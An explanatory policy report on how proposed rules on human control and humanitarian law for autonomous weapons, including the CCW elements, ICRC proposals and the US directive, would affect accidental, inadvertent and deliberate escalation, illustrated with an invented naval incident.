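# How rules on human control and humanitarian law affect escalation risks from autonomous weapons

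## Autonomous weapons, escalation and the question of indirect effects

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Since 2014 governments have discussed rules for such weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Most of the proposals have humanitarian aims: sparing civilians, upholding the law of war and keeping a person answerable for killing. Some writers on arms control claim that the same rules would also make a clash between two states less likely to grow into a war neither wanted. Others reply that the rules leave out the weapons and situations that matter most for war and peace, or that they could make such a war more likely. Judging between these views requires knowing which weapons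 count as autonomous, how conflicts grow, and what it would take for a rule with one purpose to serve another.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Armed forces divide an attack into steps, which they call the targeting cycle or kill chain. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich who favours binding rules, sets out six in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021). The force finds a possible target, fixes its position, tracks it, selects it for attack, engages it (uses force against it) and assesses the result. Machines already do much of the early work. A drone that flies between waypoints by satellite navigation does some of the finding, and hardly anyone objects. The debate centres on selecting and engaging targets, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, calls the "critical functions".

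The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* describes weapons whose sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radar signal, and which strike when the readings match a stored "target profile". The person who switches on such a weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The weapon does not need artificial intelligence to work this way, and even a landmine fits the description.

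The Israeli Harpy is Sauer's clearest example. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area for a long time until a target appears. It targets radars and attacks when it detects a matching signature, without needing human approval. Ship-defence guns such as the American Phalanx also qualify because they can fire on incoming missiles without human input, although a crew member normally watches and can break off the attack. The definition excludes remotely piloted drones whose operators pick the target and fire, missiles that lock on to a target a person has already chosen, and software that only recommends targets.

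Some CCW states tried to exclude the defence guns from the discussion by calling them "automatic" rather than autonomous. Sauer answers that engineers have no agreed distinction between the two terms, and that what matters is the function the machine performs. His broader definition is useful for studying escalation because it includes weapons that navies and air-defence units have operated for decades, and whose failures are on record.

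The ICRC also reports that armed forces now use these weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and nearly always with a human supervisor who can intervene. These are easy cases for humanitarian lawyers, because a warship is clearly a military target. But attacking one risks escalation, because it belongs to a government that may retaliate. Humanitarian concern and escalation risk can therefore arise from different weapons, and a rule that deals well with the worst humanitarian cases may not affect the most escalatory ones.

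Another difficulty, as Sauer points out, is that nobody can tell from inspecting the outside of a weapon how far it depends on human input. The difference lies mostly in software.

### How conflicts escalate

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by the research institute RAND for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Escalation can involve new weapons or targets, a wider area of fighting, the entry of new states, or a move from crisis to war. These thresholds are subjective, and opponents often misread them. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles for one air-defence target because the missiles suited the task, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

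RAND distinguishes three ways of crossing a threshold, which an invented incident can illustrate. Two states, Arden and Belmar, claim the same strait. An Arden frigate patrolling the strait carries a defence gun that can fire by itself. A Belmar surveillance drone comes close, the gun destroys it, and within the hour a Belmar shore battery fires on the frigate.

- **Deliberate escalation.** Arden's government had ordered the captain to shoot down the next drone. It expected Belmar to treat this as the first shot and thought the show of resolve worth the risk.
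- **Inadvertent escalation.** Arden's navy had set the gun to destroy any drone within five miles, on the assumption that nobody fights over cheap unmanned hardware. Belmar relied on that drone for warning of an attack on its coast, and took its loss for the start of one. Arden meant to fire but did not foresee how Belmar would read it.
- **Accidental escalation.** The captain had left the gun on automatic against missiles only. The software misclassified the drone as a missile. Nobody in Arden had decided to shoot at it.

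In every version, Belmar's officers see a drone vanish from their screens. They have to guess which version is true, and they may have little time.

The remedies also differ. RAND recommends deterrence against deliberate escalation, clearer thresholds against inadvertent escalation, and good management of one's own forces against accidents, through reliable equipment, sound rules of engagement and training. An operator with a few seconds to look at the radar picture might have saved the drone in the accident, but would have made no difference if a government had wanted it shot down. In the inadvertent case, an operator helps only if they know what the drone means to Belmar, which Arden's own admirals did not know.

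There are historical cases of both kinds of unintended escalation. In late 1950 the United States and its allies pushed north into Korea, having considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China did intervene, and the war went on for more than two further years. In August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities systematically. But the 1940 accident widened a war already in progress. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, know of no accidental war, and judge that accidents have often raised tension between countries without leading to escalation. The London raid fits poorly with that judgement as a general claim, but the passage is about nuclear-armed states at peace. In that setting, it is a caution for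 anyone who hopes that rules on autonomous weapons will prevent accidental wars, since mostly human-operated forces have not caused any. The worry must therefore be that automation will make such wars more likely, for instance through machine-speed interaction, in which opposing automated systems act and react faster than people can follow.

RAND calls the three mechanisms ideal types, and real crises mix them. Belmar's salvo was a deliberate response to what may have been an accident. Reducing the risk of one can also increase the risk of another. For example, a navy that makes its guns quicker to fire in order to deter an attack also makes a mistaken shot more likely.

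One of RAND's examples applies to the Harpy, which attacks radars. In the 1980s the political scientist Barry Posen warned that, in a conventional war in Europe, NATO would routinely attack Soviet air-defence radars and hunt Soviet missile submarines. Moscow might conclude that it was losing its ability to detect attacks and was about to lose its nuclear deterrent, and use its nuclear weapons while it still had them. Destroying a military radar can therefore be one of the more dangerous acts in a war, even though radars are clearly lawful targets under humanitarian law.

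### Crisis instability

Whether the loss of a single drone leads to escalation depends a good deal on whether Belmar can safely wait for an explanation. In crisis instability, each side fears that waiting will leave it worse off than striking first. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) traces the theory to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) by the economist Thomas Schelling. Horowitz and colleagues quote him as saying that the balance between two nuclear powers is stable only if neither side's first strike could destroy the other's ability to strike back.

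A little arithmetic shows the mechanism. Suppose Belmar's commander expects to lose ten ships if Arden strikes first and six if she does. Write *p* for the chance that Arden will attack. Waiting then costs her 10 × *p* ships on average, against six for striking now, so waiting is the better choice as long as *p* stays below 0.6. Now give both fleets weapons that reward surprise, so that the side which strikes first loses only two ships. The break-even point drops to 0.2. Arden's commander can do the same sum, and each of them knows that the other is doing it, which pushes up both estimates of *p*. Two governments that would both prefer peace can end up at war this way without a malfunction or a misread threshold. (The sum counts only ships and treats peace as free. Real governments weigh a great deal more, most of it on the side of waiting.)

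Rules might reduce the reward for a surprise attack or give each side better grounds for believing that the other will not attack. They might also have the opposite effect if they slow the defences that make a first strike unattractive.

### Two families of rules and what they are for

The proposals draw on rules on human control and on humanitarian law. Rules on human control require that people understand a weapon's use of force, limit it and can stop it. Diplomats often speak of "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced. The requirement varies with the setting. Sauer accepts that a frigate's defence system remains under human control if its designers built it to fire only at incoming anti-ship missiles and the crew uses the autonomous mode briefly and on the open sea. For a tank gun in a city, he wants an informed person to decide whether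 to fire each shell.

International humanitarian law governs conduct in war and already applies to autonomous weapons. Its principle of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and precautions in attack require commanders to do what is feasible to spare civilians. The ICRC argues that a commander using an autonomous weapon has to make these judgements in advance, for every strike the weapon might carry out wherever and whenever it is active. This is practicable only under tight limits on targets, place and time. Humanitarian law therefore overlaps with rules on human control, since a commander who can vouch for every possible strike has considerable control over the weapon. Many states now favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and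 restrict the rest.

Supporters' stated aims are mostly humanitarian. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition, warns of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and the erosion of accountability. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja, in *Balancing the lopsided debate on autonomous weapon systems*, note that supporters and opponents both rely on humanitarian arguments in public. A common argument against a ban is that machines without fear or fatigue might one day tell soldiers from civilians better than people do.

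Escalation is usually a secondary concern in the debate over autonomous weapons. The ICRC mentions it in its summary alongside the risk of harm to civilians and combatants, but then argues from humanitarian law. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* raises concerns about both breaches of the laws of war and weaker barriers between conventional and nuclear war. In an earlier article for the same association, *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, Sauer warned that interacting autonomous systems could turn a crisis into a war. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's teaching unit *Autonomy in weapons systems* makes the strongest claim, that many countries regard the risk of "flash wars" as the biggest incentive to regulate. It does not name those countries, and it follows Sauer's article so closely that the two are hardly independent sources.

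The older tradition of arms control was mainly concerned with the risk of war. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* cites a broad definition of arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies that may reduce the risk and scope of war. A humanitarian rule that calmed a crisis would indirectly serve the same purpose.

### When a rule has an indirect effect

An indirect effect, in the sense that matters here, is a change in escalation risk that comes from a rule adopted for another purpose. Good intentions are not enough to produce one, and neither is a general sense that more human control must be safer. A rule has an indirect effect on escalation only if three things are true:

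1. It changes how states design or use some weapon.
2. That change touches a known route to escalation, such as a malfunction, a misread threshold or a fear of waiting.
3. The states concerned comply.

Arden's frigate shows how easily a sensible rule can fail. A treaty requiring that a person be able to stop every autonomous weapon would change nothing on board if Arden's navy already posts a supervisor beside the gun, as most navies do. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could save many lives in a land war, but the gun would still fire on the drone.

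Arden could prevent the accident by following the rule, even in secret. But Belmar's fear of a first strike would ease only if Belmar believed that Arden was following the rule, and Belmar can observe little evidence of compliance with a rule about software.

The test shows only whether an effect exists, and that effect may be harmful. A rule that made Arden's gunners confirm every target might have saved the drone, but on another day it might let a real missile through.

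Six kinds of evidence bear on these conditions. The texts of the proposed rules show what states would have to change. Theoretical arguments explain how escalation could happen but not how often it would. Wargames and experiments show how people make choices about autonomous weapons when nothing real is at stake. Accidents with automated weapons provide real-world evidence, but they are few and happened under the practices of their time. Earlier humanitarian rules, such as those on landmines and blinding lasers, show how treaties affected other weapons. The conduct of states gives some idea of which rules governments would sign and keep.

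No dedicated treaty on autonomous weapons exists, so none of this evidence comes from observing one in operation. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the CCW states agreed only to spend two more years on an instrument whose legal form remains open. Even with a treaty in force, its effect on escalation would be hard to measure, because a war that doesn't break out leaves no record of what prevented it, and wars between well-armed states are too rare for a before-and-after comparison to settle much.

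## What the proposed rules require

Whether a rule would change how states design or use a weapon depends first on its wording. If no clause applies to the gun on Arden's frigate, for example, the rules would not protect Belmar's drone from it, even if every state complied fully. The wording alone is not enough to predict whether armed forces would obey a rule, or how much their obedience would matter in a crisis.

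The text with the widest backing is a set of "elements of an instrument", which the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. The elements are non-binding building blocks for a possible agreement, as Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, developed them from a "rolling text" that he repeatedly revised from 2024 as states accepted or rejected phrases. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, sets out the whole scheme clause by clause. States amended this version during 2026 and cut parts of it in the last days of the talks.

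The ICRC's proposals go further than the elements. The eleven guiding principles that CCW states adopted in 2019 are shorter and much more general. The United States' own rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, binds only American forces. In 2023 the United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a voluntary list of good practices that any state can endorse.

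### Which weapons the rules cover

The December text applies to any combination of weapons and technical components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. It covers a weapon even if a person set the target parameters beforehand or the user intends only to damage objects. The word "lethal" in the name therefore does not exclude a munition that targets radars.

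Delegations argued at length over the verbs, including "identify" (Varella, 2025, in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will). That word returned in the December version (Acheson, 2026, in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). Each verb adds a condition that a weapon must meet to be covered, so a government could argue that the proposed rules don't cover a weapon that selects and engages targets but relies on a separate system to identify them.

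On the last day, the chair read out the group's understanding of the final definition. According to an automatic transcript that the United Nations published, the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals to use those criteria but did not adopt them. Some states had hoped to keep ship-defence guns out of the discussion, but the definition covers Arden's gun because it can fire by itself, regardless of why Arden bought it.

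The definition excludes weapons that personnel send against a specific target or group of targets they have chosen themselves. The chair gave the example of a particular formation that personnel had identified. The rules apply if personnel specify only a class of targets, such as all radars of a certain type, and the weapon selects among them. In another United Nations transcript, one delegate objected to a draft that also referred to the moment of engagement, because he thought the important question was who had chosen the target. The moment of engagement also matters for escalation, because a munition that waits for two days near a warship someone picked in advance may strike after the two governments have agreed to stop shooting.

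### The two-tier approach and its clauses

The elements follow the two-tier approach, with prohibitions as the upper tier and conditions of use as the lower. Switzerland's delegate said he would judge the revised text partly by whether it kept that structure, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The table lists the main clauses and the purposes their drafters give for them. Its last column is an inference from the wording.

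| Clause | Stated purpose | Route to escalation it could touch |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Prevent indiscriminate attacks | Accidental: strikes that nobody intended |
| Ban on weapons that target people (ICRC proposal) | Protect civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering | Accidental: mistaken killings at a border or in a ground clash |
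| Only targets that are military by nature (ICRC proposal) | Avoid striking objects that have returned to civilian use | Slight: fewer civilian deaths that might provoke retaliation |
| Limits on duration, area and number of engagements | Let users anticipate and control effects | Accidental and inadvertent: fewer strikes, and none in areas a commander has ruled out |
| Human approval for changed mission parameters; deactivation | Keep use under human judgement and control | Accidental; machine-speed interaction, if people can act in time |
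| Legal review | Find out whether international law would prohibit use | None directly |
| Testing, training and measures against automation bias | Make sure people understand what the weapon can and cannot do | Accidental: malfunctions and operator errors |
| Clear interfaces and operating guidance | Promote accountability and reduce unintended engagements | Accidental |
| Internal investigation of incidents | Deal with possible violations of humanitarian law | Slight: lessons from some accidents |

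Most entries in the last column concern accidents. Inadvertent escalation appears once and crisis instability never does, although a ban that removed a weapon suited to surprise attack would affect crisis instability.

### What the upper tier prohibits

The December text prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also prohibits attacking civilians with autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticizes these paragraphs for largely reiterating existing law. The criticism applies equally to escalation, because repeating an existing duty does not change how a navy that already obeys it operates.

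The clause on unpredictable effects comes closest to adding something new. It forbids an attack with an autonomous weapon when the people using it cannot foresee and contain its effects to the degree that humanitarian law requires. The test therefore covers only the effects that humanitarian law regulates, such as harm to civilians. Suppose Arden releases ten loitering munitions against radars on an empty stretch of Belmar's coast. Its lawyers can foresee that the attack will destroy some radars and kill no civilians, so the clause permits it. But nobody in Arden knows whether Belmar relies on one of those radars to warn it of a missile attack, and that is the most dangerous uncertainty in the operation.

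The July 2026 draft included an engineering standard that might have been stricter. It required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which would apply to malfunctions regardless of who was harmed. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed that paragraph. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped all four terms, along with the references to design and development. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair presented the result a week later and instead described a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. That requirement has some value, but it does not give engineers a standard to meet.

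The ICRC proposes a flat ban on weapons whose functioning and effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Its main example is a weapon whose behaviour keeps changing through machine learning after activation. Of the proposed prohibitions, this one seems most likely to reduce accidental escalation, because it would keep such software out of service altogether, even in weapons that would fire only at warships.

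The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and its working paper proposes treaty language for the ban. States would not develop or use an autonomous weapon that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire the weapons. Human Rights Watch raises further concerns about algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity. The July draft contained no such ban, and the ICRC was still asking for one after the November conference, according to Anews.

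The ban covers only weapons that target people, so it would have no effect in the strait between Arden and Belmar, where the targets are ships and drones. It might do more on a land border, where it would remove autonomous sentry guns. If such a gun killed a patrol by mistake, the other government would have a far stronger reason to retaliate than if it had lost a drone. The ICRC does not make this argument, and the effect would depend on whether states post such guns along disputed borders.

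The rules on which weapons states could own also changed. Under the December text, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, except for small numbers used in training and in developing countermeasures. The chair deleted that paragraph in the final week. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. The deletion hardly matters to civilians, because the ban on use still protects them on paper. It may matter more to Belmar's admirals, who have to judge in a crisis what Arden might do with the weapons it has. Arden could break a promise not to use such weapons more quickly than a promise not to build them.

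### What the lower tier restricts

The lower tier is based on one general requirement. In the December 2025 version, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. The version of 8 November 2024 was firmer because it banned weapons operating without such control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The later version has a requirement and a list of measures instead of a ban, which leaves each state to decide what the context demands.

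Delegations also disagreed over the word order of the phrase, which became "control and human judgment" in September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged them to attach "human" to both nouns, presumably because a machine can also be said to control things. Greece's delegate preferred the older wording but accepted the new one, saying that the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. The American delegation had already argued that the whole phrase was a new term that humanitarian law does not require, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

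The December text calls for states to limit the types of targets, duration, geographical area and number of engagements for a weapon operating by itself. The expert group had already recommended restricting targets, duration and scope in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

A limit on the number of engagements lowers the chance that a weapon will strike a wrong target before a person has to reactivate it. Suppose a weapon picks the wrong target once in a hundred engagements, and that the errors are independent. If it may fire five times before reactivation, the chance of at least one wrong strike is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. If it may fire a hundred times, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real errors are often not independent. Software that mistakes one kind of drone for a missile will probably do so every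 time it meets that drone. The limit then caps how many drones Arden destroys before somebody looks, which matters because destroying twenty will look like a campaign, while destroying one may pass for a mistake.

Limits on area could also help prevent inadvertent escalation. A commander could keep autonomous weapons away from an opponent's early-warning sites or a third state's shipping lanes. But the December text gives no figures for any of these limits, so a state could set the duration at three months and the area at half an ocean and still claim that the context made this appropriate. The text also introduces the limits with "should" and ties them to harm under humanitarian law, without requiring the commander to consider what a target means to the opponent.

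The December text would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking "military objects" inside a defined perimeter. The ICRC interprets this as a limit to military objectives by nature, which are military however they are used, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. On its reading, a civilian bus that carries soldiers for an afternoon is excluded, since it may be an ordinary bus again when the weapon arrives. The restriction had been removed by July 2026, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Its reasoning is sound for protecting civilians, but the limit would still permit attacks on radars and warships. It may therefore leave unrestricted some weapons that matter strategically and could contribute to escalation.

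Two measures concern human control after launch. Under the December text, a weapon may not significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. The text also requires that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it carries a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a munition with no radio link meets this requirement if it destroys itself after an hour. A timer works about as well as a recall signal for preventing harm from forgotten weapons, but it is a poor substitute in a crisis. If Arden and Belmar agree to a ceasefire ten minutes after launch, Arden can recall only the munitions that can still receive its signal.

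The December text also does not require anyone to watch the weapon while it operates. The ICRC would add requirements for effective human supervision and timely intervention, with self-destruction only where necessary. By contrast, the United Nations transcript records Turkey's statement on the final day that the references to control and human judgement do not call for constant direct human control at every phase of use. Under that reading, a navy could withdraw the supervisor from beside the gun and still comply with the rules. Turkey's understanding does not bind other states, but the flexible wording gives them little basis for refuting it.

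### Review, testing and training

The December text asks states, before deployment and throughout a weapon's life, to conduct legal reviews, test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators and commanders, and reduce automation bias as far as possible. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) points out that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires that treaty's parties to conduct legal reviews. Turkey noted that it is not a party. Reviewers assess whether humanitarian law or another rule of international law would prohibit the weapon, not whether an opponent might mistake its behaviour for the start of a war.

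Testing is more promising. At the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026) of the last session, Mexico's delegate argued that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Such tests can reveal misclassifications before a crisis, whether the software is targeting people or objects. But they reproduce encounters between opposing systems badly, because no navy can test its gun against an opponent's secret software. A clean trial record is therefore weak evidence of how two such systems would behave towards each other.

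Training and attention to automation bias would help the operator in the accidental version of the frigate story, who has a few seconds to notice that the "missile" is flying at the speed of a drone. All of these duties also apply in peacetime, when states build and test their weapons. Most of the other clauses apply only in armed conflict, because that is what humanitarian law governs. According to Human Rights Watch, the final elements narrowed their scope from international law in general to humanitarian law alone. Lawyers tend to set a low threshold for armed conflict between states, so the frigate's shot may itself trigger humanitarian law, but the law would generally not cover the patrols and alerts that led up to it.

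### Where escalation and unintended engagements appear

The December CCW text does not use the word "escalation". Its only reference to preventing something close to accidental escalation is in a paragraph on accountability, which calls for states to provide understandable human-machine interfaces, operating guidance, and training, both to promote human responsibility and "to mitigate the risk of unintended engagements".

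The paragraph was still there in March 2026, when Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed it. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the September cuts, which is weak evidence that the phrase survived, since a short account of late-night cuts may well omit a subordinate clause. Neither that account nor the chair's explanation of his final revisions mentions a clause on escalation. The drafts probably never contained one. The group's mandate was tied to the humanitarian purposes of the CCW, so a delegate who wanted to discuss crisis stability would have had to explain why it belonged there.

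In March 2026, the ICRC added a summary to its October 2025 position paper. The summary lists "the danger of conflict escalation" as a concern, but none of the bans and limits in it refers to escalation. The 2019 guiding principles do not mention escalation. They affirm that humanitarian law applies and that humans remain responsible, and they call for risk assessment and for safeguards against hacking and false data. Those safeguards could prevent an accident or stop a third party from provoking one.

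The January 2023 version of the American directive aims, among other things, to minimise the probability and consequences of failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The accidental version of the story about Belmar's drone fits this definition, even though no civilians are nearby. The directive lists human error, software faults, jamming, decoys and enemy cyberattacks among the causes of failure. It requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt. A weapon must also complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get the operator's input.

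This is a direct safeguard against accidental escalation, and a stronger one than anything in the elements. The difference is clearest after an incident. The December text calls for states to investigate incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law. Mistakenly shooting down a military drone may not violate humanitarian law, because the drone was a lawful target, so the duty to investigate may not apply even though the incident could start a war.

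The directive also has gaps. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define what is appropriate. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before fielding, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need, which might well arise in a crisis. The directive addresses engagements that commanders did not intend. If it had applied to Arden's admirals, they could still have ordered the gun to destroy every drone within five miles and misjudged how Belmar would interpret that.

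The 2023 Political Declaration contains similar safeguards against failure, including the ability to detect unintended behaviour and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows it. It is also the clearest case of a clause on escalation being dropped from a draft. The February 2023 version called on states to maintain human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed that November omitted this sentence.

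### What falls outside the rules

The CCW definition includes defences against incoming munitions, but the clauses barely restrict them. A gun that fires at missiles over open water would pass nearly every test in the December text without modification, because it attacks military objects within a short range and for a short time, and its crew can switch it off. Turkey also recorded its understanding that the paragraph on human control allows autonomous self-protection within parameters that a person has authorised. The American directive explicitly exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review if they defend manned bases or vessels against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at objects. Such defences have to react in seconds, so the exemption covers the weapons most likely to be involved if machines begin to interact faster than people can follow. Of the duties in the elements,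 only testing and training offer much help in Arden's accident.

Decision-support software falls more completely outside the proposed rules because it does not engage targets itself. The ICRC's position paper also sets such tools aside. An officer who approves forty recommendations an hour without checking them may have less influence over events than a sailor supervising an automatic gun, but the rules cover only the gun. The clause on automation bias also applies only to autonomous weapons. Of these texts, only the Political Declaration covers decision-support software, because it applies to military uses of AI in general, but it is voluntary.

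Opponents would also learn very little from each other under these rules. The December text encourages states to exchange legal review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It does not require them to notify other states of a deployment, explain an accident to the government whose property was hit, or keep a hotline open. Arden's mechanisms for investigation are internal. If its navy finds within the hour that a software fault destroyed the drone, the elements do not require Arden to tell Belmar.

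The proposed rules do not cover the decision to go to war. The UN Charter governs when a state may use force, while humanitarian law governs how it fights. A government could therefore follow every rule and still, in practice, hand part of that decision to a weapon. Suppose Belmar programs its shore battery to return fire at any warship that shoots first. The targets are military, the area is a few miles of sea, the weapon has passed its tests, and an officer can switch it off. If the battery fires twenty seconds after Arden's gun hits the drone, Belmar may have fully complied with the rules on autonomous weapons.

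## Theoretical arguments about human control

Belmar's shore battery could fire back within twenty seconds because no officer had to approve the shot. An officer who had to approve it might have radioed the frigate, asked whether anybody else had seen an attack, or waited a minute. Writers who expect human control to reduce escalation rely on moments like this. Their arguments explain how a person could interrupt an exchange of fire that nobody wanted and what might prevent her from doing so, but they cannot establish how often either would happen.

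### How a person could interrupt an exchange

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) gives the fullest version of the case, starting with a military incentive. A remotely piloted drone must send images to an operator and wait for a command, so it reacts more slowly than a drone whose software chooses the target on board. Each side therefore has a reason to remove the operator, and a stronger one if it suspects that its rival has already done so. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, conceded this in 2016. He said that the United States would delegate lethal decisions only where events move too fast for people to react, as in cyber and electronic warfare, but that a less scrupulous competitor might force it to reconsider.

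Altmann and Sauer imagine two opposing swarms of autonomous drones, each coordinating among themselves, close together in a severe crisis. The software on each side has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of attack, either by evading or by shooting back before it loses its weapons. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, a sudden turn by the other swarm, or a malfunction could set off the first shot. The other side's sensors then detect a real shot, and its software returns fire. From that point on, both systems may be working as designed. The two states could go from crisis to war before either government knew that anything had happened.

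A person in the firing decision could lower the risk of escalation by adding delay, which gives governments time to talk even if that person doesn't understand what is happening. The person may also recognise a false alarm. Altmann and Sauer point to the Cold War, when American and Soviet warning systems several times reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. Sunlight reflecting off clouds caused one false alarm, and a training tape loaded by accident caused another. Each time people checked again and held back, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. They had time to do so because ballistic missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers take hours.

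This history supports a rule on human control less than it seems to. People had time to check because the two countries were far apart, not because of a treaty. A rule can require a person to use whatever time a weapon's flight allows but cannot make the flight longer.

Sauer's 2021 article explains why recognition is hard to automate. Machines outperform people only in the narrow situations engineers have trained them for, whereas a person can grasp that a situation is unusual and ask what it means. He also argues that people are less prone to mass error. Good software still contains 0.1 to 0.5 errors per thousand lines, so a weapon with six million lines of code would have 600 to 3,000 errors, and every copy would have the same ones. Forty drones running one program would misread a glint of sunlight in the same way, while forty officers probably would not.

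His example is a simulated attack that General David Goldfein, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, presented at the Dubai Airshow in 2019. A satellite detected an enemy warship and relayed the target data to surveillance aircraft and command posts, which passed the job to a destroyer. A person decided only whether to launch the destroyer's missile. If the satellite had identified the wrong ship, the officer on the destroyer would have been the last person able to notice the mistake.

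Human control would address only part of the problem, though. Altmann and Sauer also expect governments to be tempted to launch deliberate attacks with autonomous swarms, because swarms are cheap, hard to stop and put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk. Swarms would keep nearly all of these advantages even if operators in a bunker had to approve every strike.

### The flash crash and its limits as an analogy

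No two armed forces have yet fought each other with fully automated weapons, so writers look for comparable events elsewhere. They most often cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share indices and some leading stocks in New York suddenly collapsed. High-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, played an essential part. When one program sells, the price falls, which may trigger other programs to sell too. According to Altmann and Sauer, circuit breakers (mechanisms that suspend trading when prices move too sharply) ended the slide, but small crashes and interventions still occurred daily when they wrote.

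They also cite a less serious case from 2011. Two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs responded to each other for weeks, until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. One seller noticed and stepped in before anybody bought it.

Both cases show that programs can drive each other to results that no owner wanted, even when none of them is faulty. But markets differ from war in several ways. Most importantly, a market has a common authority that can halt all the traders at once, whereas Arden and Belmar have no authority above them and nobody can switch off both their weapons. An exchange can also cancel a mistaken trade, but nobody can reverse the sinking of a frigate. Finally, trading programs interact every day, so regulators can study their behaviour and adjust the rules, while two navies' software may interact for the first time during the crisis itself.

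The bookseller, however, ended the spiral without a common authority, because a loop of action and reaction stops when either side stops responding. But he risked nothing by stopping. Arden's captain can't be sure that the incoming missiles are part of a loop that began with an error. If Belmar is attacking deliberately and he holds his fire, he may lose the ship. A regulator removes that risk by stopping everyone together, and a treaty could do the same only if each side trusted the other to stop as well.

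The market analogy also gives some support to a less alarming view. If small crashes happen daily and do little lasting damage, perhaps most unwanted interactions between weapons would also end without escalating. The circuit breakers were rules that people had written in advance, so the analogy supports automatic halts at least as well as it supports having an officer approve each shot.

### An illustrative model of delay

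A simple model with invented numbers can separate the benefit of delay from the benefit of recognizing a false alarm. Arden's sensors report a shot that never happened, and Arden and its opponent each answer every apparent shot with one of their own after 0.5 seconds. In the first minute, 120 shots follow. If a person on each side reviews every apparent shot, so that each answer takes 30 seconds, only two shots follow in that minute, even if the reviewers approve everything. If the two governments need five minutes to reach each other on a hotline, the automatic forces would have fired 600 shots by then, while forces with human review would have fired ten.

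Real exchanges would be less regular than the model. Missiles take time to arrive, a fleet might answer one shot with twenty, and many frigates carry fewer than the sixty missiles each side fires in the model's first minute. The figure of 120 stands for everything the two ships can fire before anyone intervenes.

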